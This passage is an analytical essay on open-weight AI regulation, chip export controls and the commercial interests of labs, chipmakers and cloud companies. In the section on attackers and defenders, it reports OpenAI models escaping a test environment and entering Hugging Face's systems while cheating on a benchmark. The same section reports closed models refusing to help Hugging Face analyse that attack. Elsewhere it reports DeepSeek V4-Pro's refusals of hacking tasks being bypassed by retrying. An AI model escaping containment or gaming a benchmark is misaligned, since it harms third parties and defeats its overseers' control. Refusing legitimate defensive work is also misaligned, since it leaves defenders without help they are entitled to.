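When the US government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic cut off every customer within hours, and it later added a filter that blocked the reported attack. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, it could not have shut down or filtered the copies people had already downloaded. Shutdown rules would therefore effectively ban open weights. Several other safety duties are also harder for open-weight developers to meet.

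### Duties that open-weight developers can and can't meet

Publishing a model's weights permanently removes several of the developer's options for dealing with misuse, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. They may not even need to, since when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

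| Duty | Closed lab | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Can do it | Can do it |
| Publish a safety framework | Can do it | Can do it |
| Report incidents | Can find them in its own records | Knows only what others tell it |
| Monitor users and ban dangerous ones | Can do it | Only on a service it runs itself |
| Repair a safeguard | For all users at once | Only in new downloads |
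| Withdraw the model | Can do it | Can stop offering it, but copies remain |
| Pay for harm done with modified versions | Can limit changes and charge customers for the risk | Can't prevent changes, and has no price to raise on a free download |

The last duty could be the most expensive. Suppose a closed lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue expects to pay $50 million a year in damages. It could recover the money by raising prices 0.1 per cent. An open-weight developer with the same expected damages would have to pay them from what it earns from hosting, support or another business.

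Both open-weight and closed models can be tested before release, because nobody outside the company has the weights yet. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

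The same test can still be harder for an open-weight model to pass. If a closed model is good at designing weapons, its developer can add filters and monitoring and ask the regulator to judge the product as customers will use it. An open-weight developer can't rely on such protections because users can remove them. It might have to keep the weights private or make the model less capable. This would give closed labs a commercial advantage even if the regulator treated both models fairly.

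### Europe's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from keeping technical documents for the authorities, writing documentation for businesses that build on their models, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

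The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The most capable open-weight models are therefore likely to have the same duties as closed ones. For smaller models the savings are modest, because the exemption removes only part of the cost of documents and quality management, which The Future Society estimated at €360,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations.

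The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer loses the exemption if it allows only non-commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a special licence. Developers may still sell optional support or a premium version, which suits those that give a model away and earn money from services around it.

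Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, that means more than 3 × 10²⁴. Almost all businesses that adapt open models use far less, so the rule spares them a lot of paperwork. Removing a model's safeguards also usually takes far less computing, so someone who does this would not normally have a provider's duties.

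Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require changes to a model and fine its provider, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market. For an open-weight model, a recall could end official downloads and the developer's own hosting, but it would not remove the copies on other people's computers.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

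Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days after its launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several restrictions in 2025 but dropped them all. One would have put Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, effectively cutting off American access to their models without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

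David Sacks wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Axios named neither the source nor the labs.

The same week, officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs routinely use the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The administration defended this use but called large-scale, covert distillation theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over it.

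Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. The claim about Fable and K3 is harder to assess. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks when K3 appeared, which left little time to copy it, although Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models.

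### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also wrote that open models increase competition and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier.

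The letter's signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but thought prohibition was the wrong response because people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. On distillation, they wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, not sweeping limits on the technique itself.

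The first version had 25 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the same letter with a much longer list:

| Main business | First 25 signatories | Some later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hardware | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | AMD, Intel, Lenovo |
| Cloud, software, security and telecoms | Microsoft, IBM, Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Amazon, CoreWeave, Cloudflare, SAP |
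| Developing models | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Cohere |
| Using, sharing or comparing models | Arena, Hugging Face, Perplexity, Replit | Notion, Spotify, Uber |
| Investors and start-up groups | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | ARK Invest, General Catalyst |
| Nonprofits | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI |
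| Mining | Mariana Minerals | |

Early reports that OpenAI and Google had not signed the letter were soon out of date. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed but Google had not. Both had signed by the end of that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August, and Anthropic was not among them.

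### Why chip sellers, clouds and two closed labs signed

Nvidia has an interest in open models because every additional model that people run creates demand for its chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. Users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. Cloud companies have a similar interest because they can charge for running a model no matter who made it.

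Companies that build on models want cheap ones. Replit, which sells AI tools for making software, signed the letter, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models would bring welcome "price pressure". In AISI's tests, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. If a ban removed the cheaper model, Anthropic could keep customers like Replit without matching its price.

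OpenAI and Google had more to lose from open competitors, but both release some open models, and Google has a cloud business. Forlini suggests that OpenAI worried about officials dictating which models companies may offer. OpenAI had worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, shortly after Anthropic's models went offline.

Signing also required little of them. The letter commits nobody to releasing anything, and as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, it doesn't mention China or Moonshot. A company could therefore sign it and still want Washington to restrict Chinese models. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly lobbying together that summer and raising alarms about Chinese open-source models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated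 White House bans*, which cites the New York Times, both companies pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI said that both open and closed models had a role to play. If these reports are right, OpenAI's signature is a poor guide to what it asked for in private.

Anthropic might have avoided a lot of criticism by signing too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes it as the only frontier lab that declined.

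### Do open weights help attackers or defenders?

A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave the signatories a good example. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions.

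Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses this incident to argue that governments should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July to develop and share open security tools. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that those three companies were absent at the launch.

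The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but not that everyone needs to be able to download it, since closed labs could give vetted security teams access to models with fewer restrictions. However, the labs would then decide who counts as a defender, and a company under attack may not have time to apply.

AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If a closed model's hacking skills prove more harmful than expected, its developer can restrict them, but an open model with the same skills can't be withdrawn once it is published.

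Amodei's main objection to the letter was about biology. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and fix it quickly. Developing a vaccine takes much longer, and he worries that future models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Giving defenders the same model wouldn't help much. So the signatories' argument is fairly good for hacking but weak for pandemics. Even if a model is safe to publish today, its successor may not be.

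### Testing the charge of protectionism

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He granted that a ban on American businesses using them would protect American AI companies from competition, which would have been a clear commercial gain for Anthropic. He rejected such a ban and argued that it would do little about attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

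He asked for three other measures, the first being tighter controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These would help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese rivals. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the controls would also help the Chinese labs' other American competitors, including those that publish weights, and American companies could keep using the Chinese models already available. Amodei's greatest fear was that China's government would obtain stronger AI than the United States. He pointed out that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military, which would take no customers from Anthropic. Chip controls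 would address that danger, so protectionism isn't needed to explain why he wants them.

The charge is more convincing for the second measure, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. It would protect Anthropic's product from copying, and OpenAI's too. Amodei argues on security grounds that distillation lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. That is a good reason for people who already support chip controls, but for others the measure mostly protects the labs' investment.

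The labs have achieved some of this protection without a new law. The Business Times reports that Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, is behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation have become more effective. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

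The letter's signatories also accepted targeted action against unlawful copying, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about how far a law should go. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in effect restrict independently built models. A narrow rule against fraudulent accounts would avoid most of that problem, but requiring every open-weight developer to prove where its training data came from would give closed labs a much larger advantage.

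The third measure was mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so the testing would do little to shut out small competitors. Its effect on larger ones depends on where the limit is set. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so a limit based on those models' abilities would probably have let Moonshot publish it. A lower limit might have blocked the release of K3's weights while allowing closed labs to sell stronger models with filters.

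The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to review models from rivals such as Meta and SpaceX's AI business as well as their own, while some rivals preferred it to concentrate on the two leaders. The leaders already expected reviews, so they had a commercial interest in extending them, which would have raised their rivals' costs without adding to their own. They also had a fair complaint, because reviewing only two companies would have given the others an advantage.

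Testing also works badly if only one country requires it. An American law would bind Reflection, an American company, more surely than Moonshot, which is Chinese. Congress could address this by barring American companies from hosting untested models, but that would amount to a ban on models from any developer that refused the tests. Amodei answered that testing would have to be global. He thought China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons, because it would be in danger too.

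The White House did almost the opposite of what the two labs had wanted. Its framework, finished in August, invites companies to submit closed models for voluntary review before release. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, but Zhou reports that Washington was restricting Chinese models in other ways, including procurement bans. A new licensing rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times.

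## Chipmakers and export controls

Most AI safety rules affect chipmakers only through their customers, who may need more or less computing as a result. Export controls restrict chip sales directly and can close a whole country to chipmakers. When Dario Amodei asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China in July 2026, Congress was already considering three bills that would impose them.

### How the controls work and what they are for

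American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain goods to certain countries. The department can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. It requires a licence to send AI chips above a performance limit it sets to China and several other countries. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid them by shipping directly from Taiwan.

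Some people support the controls as safety policy. Anyone can copy a model in minutes, but advanced chips are physical, expensive and made in very few factories, which makes them the easiest part of AI to restrict. With fewer chips, Chinese labs should take longer to train models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and American labs should feel less pressure to rush. The latest rule, from November 2026, partly reflects this thinking. Its text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), aims to hinder companies from "countries of concern" that use American chips to train advanced "Super Intelligence" models.

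The export controls impose no safety duties. An American lab can buy as many chips as it can afford without testing its models, and a careful Chinese lab faces the same limits as a reckless one. Many supporters of the controls care mainly about China's military or about keeping an American lead. The US government has also treated the controls as something to trade for money, though a payment doesn't make a chip any less useful to an army or a reckless lab. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*.

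### Four years of changing limits

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered processors that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. The October 2023 rule stopped this by relying mainly on processing performance, with the limit of 4,800 described earlier. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it still runs trained models well.

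In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 chip needed an export licence too. It granted some licences in August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million of revenue under them, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of its annual report.

The administration then loosened the controls in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so it scores about 15,800, more than six times the score of the chip the government had restricted eight months earlier.

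By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

The department tightened the rules again on 16 November with an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual consultation. Exporters now need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. The rule also restricts supplies to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power to train AI. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

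The same document formally repealed a worldwide licensing rule from the Biden administration. The department had announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Reuters reports that the long gap before a replacement let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

### What the controls have cost Nvidia

The H20 restriction shows a chipmaker's losses most clearly because it came suddenly and Nvidia published the results. The table combines figures from Nvidia (2025) and The Decoder. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the products.

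| Nvidia, quarter ending 27 April 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | $44.1 billion |
| H20 sales before the restriction | $4.6 billion |
| H20 sales it could not complete | $2.5 billion |
| Charge for unsold H20 stock and commitments to suppliers | $4.5 billion |
| Adjusted gross margin | 61% |
| Adjusted gross margin without the charge | 71.3% |

At a margin of 71.3 per cent, the $2.5 billion of lost sales would have brought in about $1.8 billion of gross profit. Adding the $4.5 billion charge gives a loss of about $6.3 billion in one quarter. That is about 630 times the $10 million a year that the hypothetical safety law cost the large lab in the earlier example.

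The loss over a full year is harder to estimate. Chinese customers wanted about $7.1 billion of H20s in that quarter, or $28 billion at a yearly rate, and Nvidia sold them less than $5 billion in the end. The lost sales would then be about $24 billion, or 11 per cent of its actual revenue of $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026. This estimate could be too high if customers were stocking up because they expected a ban, or too low if their demand would have grown as quickly as everyone else's.

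China still accounted for $19.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue that year, or 9 per cent, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). More than three-quarters of this came from products other than the H20. The figure is based on where Nvidia's direct customers have their headquarters, so it would leave out sales to a Singaporean company that rents the chips to Chinese labs. Nvidia's real dependence on Chinese demand may therefore be greater.

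China's share of Nvidia's revenue has since fallen. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, puts Nvidia's latest quarterly sales in China at $2.4 billion, all from less advanced chips. That is about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion quarterly revenue. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter and assumes that none of it will come from data-centre computing in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

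### Scarce chips can go to someone else

These calculations treat every sale that Nvidia can't make in China as lost. If chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of them elsewhere.

Suppose a new rule blocks $10 billion of Nvidia's sales to China, and Nvidia's gross margin is 75 per cent, as it was in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). If its suppliers have spare capacity, Nvidia could have served both China and its other customers, so it loses $7.5 billion of gross profit. If its suppliers are already making all they can, Nvidia loses $1.5 billion if other customers buy 80 per cent of the blocked chips at the same price, and nothing if they buy them all at that price.

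Nvidia has recently been much closer to the second and third cases than the first. In November 2025 Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but its revenue figures support the claim. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing sales to China, and actual revenue was almost $8 billion higher. That quarter's revenue was up $58.8 billion from a year earlier, an increase three times as large as Chinese customers' spending in the whole of the previous financial year.

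With supply this tight, a sale to China may be worth less to Nvidia than a sale at home. The H200 licence requires the chips to be inspected in the United States, so they are subject to a 25 per cent import tariff on their way from Taiwan. If Nvidia paid the tariff on a chip it sold for $30,000, it would keep $22,500 before other costs. A Chinese customer would have to pay $40,000 to match an American who offered $30,000.

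The H20 charge was so large because finished chips are harder to redirect than factory capacity. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and customers elsewhere could buy better chips. A rule that gives chipmakers time to change their orders therefore costs them much less than one that takes effect overnight, even if both block the same sales.

Nvidia still has good reasons to care about China. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. If American cloud companies cut their spending, Nvidia could be left with far more unsold stock than it had in 2025, and China's many willing buyers would then be very useful. A fund manager whose firm owns Nvidia shares told Fortune (2025) that China was "a massive untapped opportunity".

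Lobbying is also cheap by comparison. Republican senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting his earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. At a 75 per cent margin, the company earns that much gross profit from about eight minutes of sales.

### The three chip bills

The bills before Congress would make it harder for a president to relax the export controls again, and would extend the controls to chips already abroad and to the machines that make chips. Supporters want to attach the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

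| Bill | Main effect | Companies most affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar ones to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Nvidia, AMD and their Chinese customers |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden country | Chipmakers and foreign data centres |
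| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, with 150 days to align their rules | ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Chinese chip factories |

The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would change little at first, because the United States already bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as Tang (2026) notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Nvidia would mainly lose the chance that Trump will allow Blackwell sales, as he did with the H200. An earlier version of the bill would have banned Blackwell sales for two years. The bill also deals with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries.

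The Chip Security Act is unusual because it might help Nvidia against smaller chipmakers. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) explains that the mechanism could be software that checks a chip's location or "periodic" inspections of the data centre. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming could move incriminating items beforehand.

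Nvidia has already built tracking software, called Fleet Intelligence, and announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. If such a system costs $50 million to develop, that is about an hour of Nvidia's revenue, but a tenth of a year's revenue for a chip start-up that earns $500 million. A fixed cost like this can keep new competitors out. The advantage would disappear if foreign customers avoided tracking by buying chips from countries that don't require it.

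The MATCH Act matters most to equipment makers. ASML, whose machines print the patterns on silicon wafers, expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, ten times Nvidia's latest share. Only some of those sales would be at risk, because the act targets the tools for advanced chips. Negotiators also softened its terms, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. American equipment makers could gain, since they already face US limits and would lose fewer Chinese orders to Dutch and Japanese competitors.

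### The defence bill in December

By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The last important approval for the chip measures came on 3 December, when Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal wrote the next day that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the three bills and that a final text could appear within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

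All three bills passed a House committee with votes from both parties, and senators put them into their own defence package.

### Anthropic leaves its trade association

Anthropic supports all three bills. In early 2026, Amodei lobbied senators of both parties for limits on chip exports, and after meeting him, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren announced that she and Banks would introduce a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*.

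In September Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large Washington trade association, because ITI was trying to stop the bills. Axios' *Scoop* reports that ITI had written to the armed services committees asking them to remove the three measures from the defence bill. ITI argued that the measures would weaken American companies in world markets, and called an 18-month restriction "an eternity". A spokesperson said the position reflected a "broad consensus" of ITI's members.

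The members of the association fighting the bills include Nvidia, which stands to lose sales, but also OpenAI and Google, which compete with the same Chinese labs as Anthropic. If weaker Chinese labs are good for Anthropic's business, they should be good for OpenAI's too. Yet OpenAI stayed in the association during this fight, just after a summer when it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models.

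OpenAI may have disagreed with ITI and thought the matter too small to leave over. It may also want to keep good relations with Nvidia, or with a White House that had opposed an early version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Google has more obvious reasons to side with ITI because it sells much more than AI models. None of this shows which side either company would have taken on a particular bill. Anthropic's departure is better evidence, but it shows only that Anthropic cared a lot about the bills, not whether it cared more about security or about its competitors.

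The bills also have supporters that don't sell AI models, such as the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass. In Yandle's terms, these groups are the Baptists, though their cause is national security more than AI safety.

### Do controls build up Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. The White House has argued more specifically that China will find it harder to overtake American chipmakers while Chinese companies depend on them.

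Export controls could plausibly strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. A Chinese lab that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier such as Huawei and rewrite its software for the new chips. The sales help fund Huawei's next chip, while the lab's engineers find faults in the current one. Eventually Huawei could compete with Nvidia in other countries. In 2025, Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said the restrictions were "fueling domestic chipmaking in China", Daily Sabah reported.

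Some of this might have happened anyway. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022. After Washington allowed H200 sales, Nvidia warned investors in early 2026 that it didn't know whether China would let the chips in. If Beijing wants to reserve its market for Chinese chipmakers, Nvidia can't keep that market even with American permission to export. Huang could fairly reply that Beijing became so determined because it had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. But in that case, selling more chips now may not repair the damage.

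The argument is also much weaker if the MATCH Act works, because Huawei gains little from a protected market if its manufacturers can't get the machines to make enough good chips. Banning chip sales to China while selling it the equipment to make replacements would be the worst combination for Nvidia, and would make little sense for anyone worried about Chinese AI.

### Do they slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of export controls can point to Moonshot, which expects much longer gaps between its major models if it loses access to overseas computing. They can also point to smuggling. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang conceded to senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Smuggling is evidence that the chips matter, since nobody would take the risk for something they could easily replace, but it also shows that some chips get past the controls.

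Export controls, as the government ran them, didn't keep China far behind in AI. Kimi K3 came close to the top of industry benchmarks almost four years after the first controls, and the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones at hacking. But this is weak evidence about how well strict controls would work, because Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in Malaysia or Singapore for most of that time.

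Chinese labs can also adapt, perhaps by using chips more efficiently or learning more from American models. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that China is expanding distillation to get around the latest restrictions. Distillation reduces the computing needed to build a model, but not to run it for millions of customers. Controls might therefore limit a Chinese lab's sales more than its best benchmark score. That would help its American competitors, but do less to stop a small group that needs only one copy of a dangerous model.

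In July, Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This is weak evidence that the controls do more than strengthen Chinese chipmakers, since the government would have less reason to complain if that were their only effect. But complaining is easy, and one of the three bills would hurt those chipmakers directly.

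### Who gains commercially

American labs gain first, and export controls, unlike most safety laws, cost them almost nothing. If the imaginary lab with $50 billion in revenue kept an extra 2 per cent of sales because Chinese models arrived later, it would earn $500 million more at a 50 per cent margin, without having to publish reports or delay releases. Anthropic is therefore much more clearly a bootlegger on export controls than on the Massachusetts evaluations, even if Amodei's fears about China are sincere.

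The labs may also get more chips, but the effect is probably small. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 880,000 chips approved for China would be worth $22 billion. Even if Nvidia made all of them, that would be only about 5 per cent of its annual sales at the latest rate.

Chinese chipmakers also gain, though more slowly, if they can get the equipment to make chips for the customers Nvidia can no longer supply. Chinese AI labs lose, because they have to pay more for worse chips or go without. The same ban can therefore benefit both American labs, whose Chinese competitors become weaker, and Chinese chipmakers, which no longer have to compete with Nvidia.

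Nvidia's interests are more mixed than its opposition suggests. A ban on exporting its chips costs it money, though less while supply is short, and a tracking rule might cost it less than it costs smaller competitors. The MATCH Act could help Nvidia, because it would hold back the Chinese companies that Huang warns about. ITI asked Congress to drop all three measures.

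## Cloud companies: buyers of chips and sellers of computing

Cloud companies are among Nvidia's largest customers, so a limit on its sales to China can leave more chips for them to buy. But they also sell computing around the world, so they lose business when a government restricts where they can put chips or whom they can serve. They have less at stake in disputes between closed and open-weight developers, since they host both kinds of model.

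Cloud companies therefore support some rules and oppose others. In February 2025 Microsoft criticized a rule that limited exports of AI chips, but later that year it supported a bill that would have limited those exports in a different way.

### First claim on scarce chips

That bill was the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American buyers go ahead of customers in China and other "countries of concern". The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, and six senators introduced a separate version in November. Under the November text, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a chipmaker that wanted a licence to export advanced chips to those countries would have had to certify that:

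- it had publicly offered the chips to American buyers, given them at least 15 business days to respond and preferred any who wanted them;
- it had no backlog of American orders for those chips, or for comparable ones made in a similar way;
- it could not reasonably foresee such a backlog in the next 12 months;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

Without the certificate, the Commerce Department would have had to refuse the licence, which during a shortage would have worked much like a ban. Applicants would have had to take account of what they had told their investors, and Nvidia told its investors that same month that cloud GPUs were sold out.

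Cloud companies would have paid almost nothing for this, because the chipmaker would have done the paperwork. If the bill let a cloud company get 20,000 chips six months earlier, and the company rented out each one for $3 an hour, 80 per cent of the time, it would gain about $210 million in sales, or $105 million in profit at a 50 per cent margin. The gain would come more slowly if the blocked chips were H20s, because Nvidia would first have to make something that American clouds wanted.

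The bill would also have helped American clouds abroad. Buyers in some countries outside the "countries of concern" had also needed chip licences. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, they had needed one for any quantity of advanced chips, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis explain in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The bill would have removed this requirement in such countries for "trusted United States persons" that kept ownership and control of the chips.

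To earn that status, a company would have had to meet security standards, pass yearly checks and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 per cent of the company. Microsoft would probably have qualified easily. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it in the United States, according to its paper *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025). The paper also lists Saudi Arabia and the Emirates among the countries where American companies have significant data centres. A foreign cloud company competing for the same customers there would still have needed licences.

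### Supply or security?

Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, as did Anthropic. Nvidia opposed it. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, calls this a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers. Google and Meta took no public position.

The bill also had "Baptists", who supported it on principle rather than for profit. One was Americans for Responsible Innovation, which sells neither chips nor computing and welcomed the Senate vote. Its spokesman pointed out that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H100 (MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*). The bill would have kept the B30A from Chinese labs for as long as American buyers were waiting for similar chips.

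Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that this was protectionism. In his view, the bill would have rationed even older chips that posed no threat to national security in order to favour American customers. The way the bill worked supports his point, because its main test was whether an American customer wanted the chip, and it took no account of what the Chinese buyer planned to do with it. If American demand had fallen, Nvidia could have certified that no American customer was waiting and applied to sell the same chips to the same Chinese lab. The department could still have refused, but Nvidia would have met the new certification requirement.

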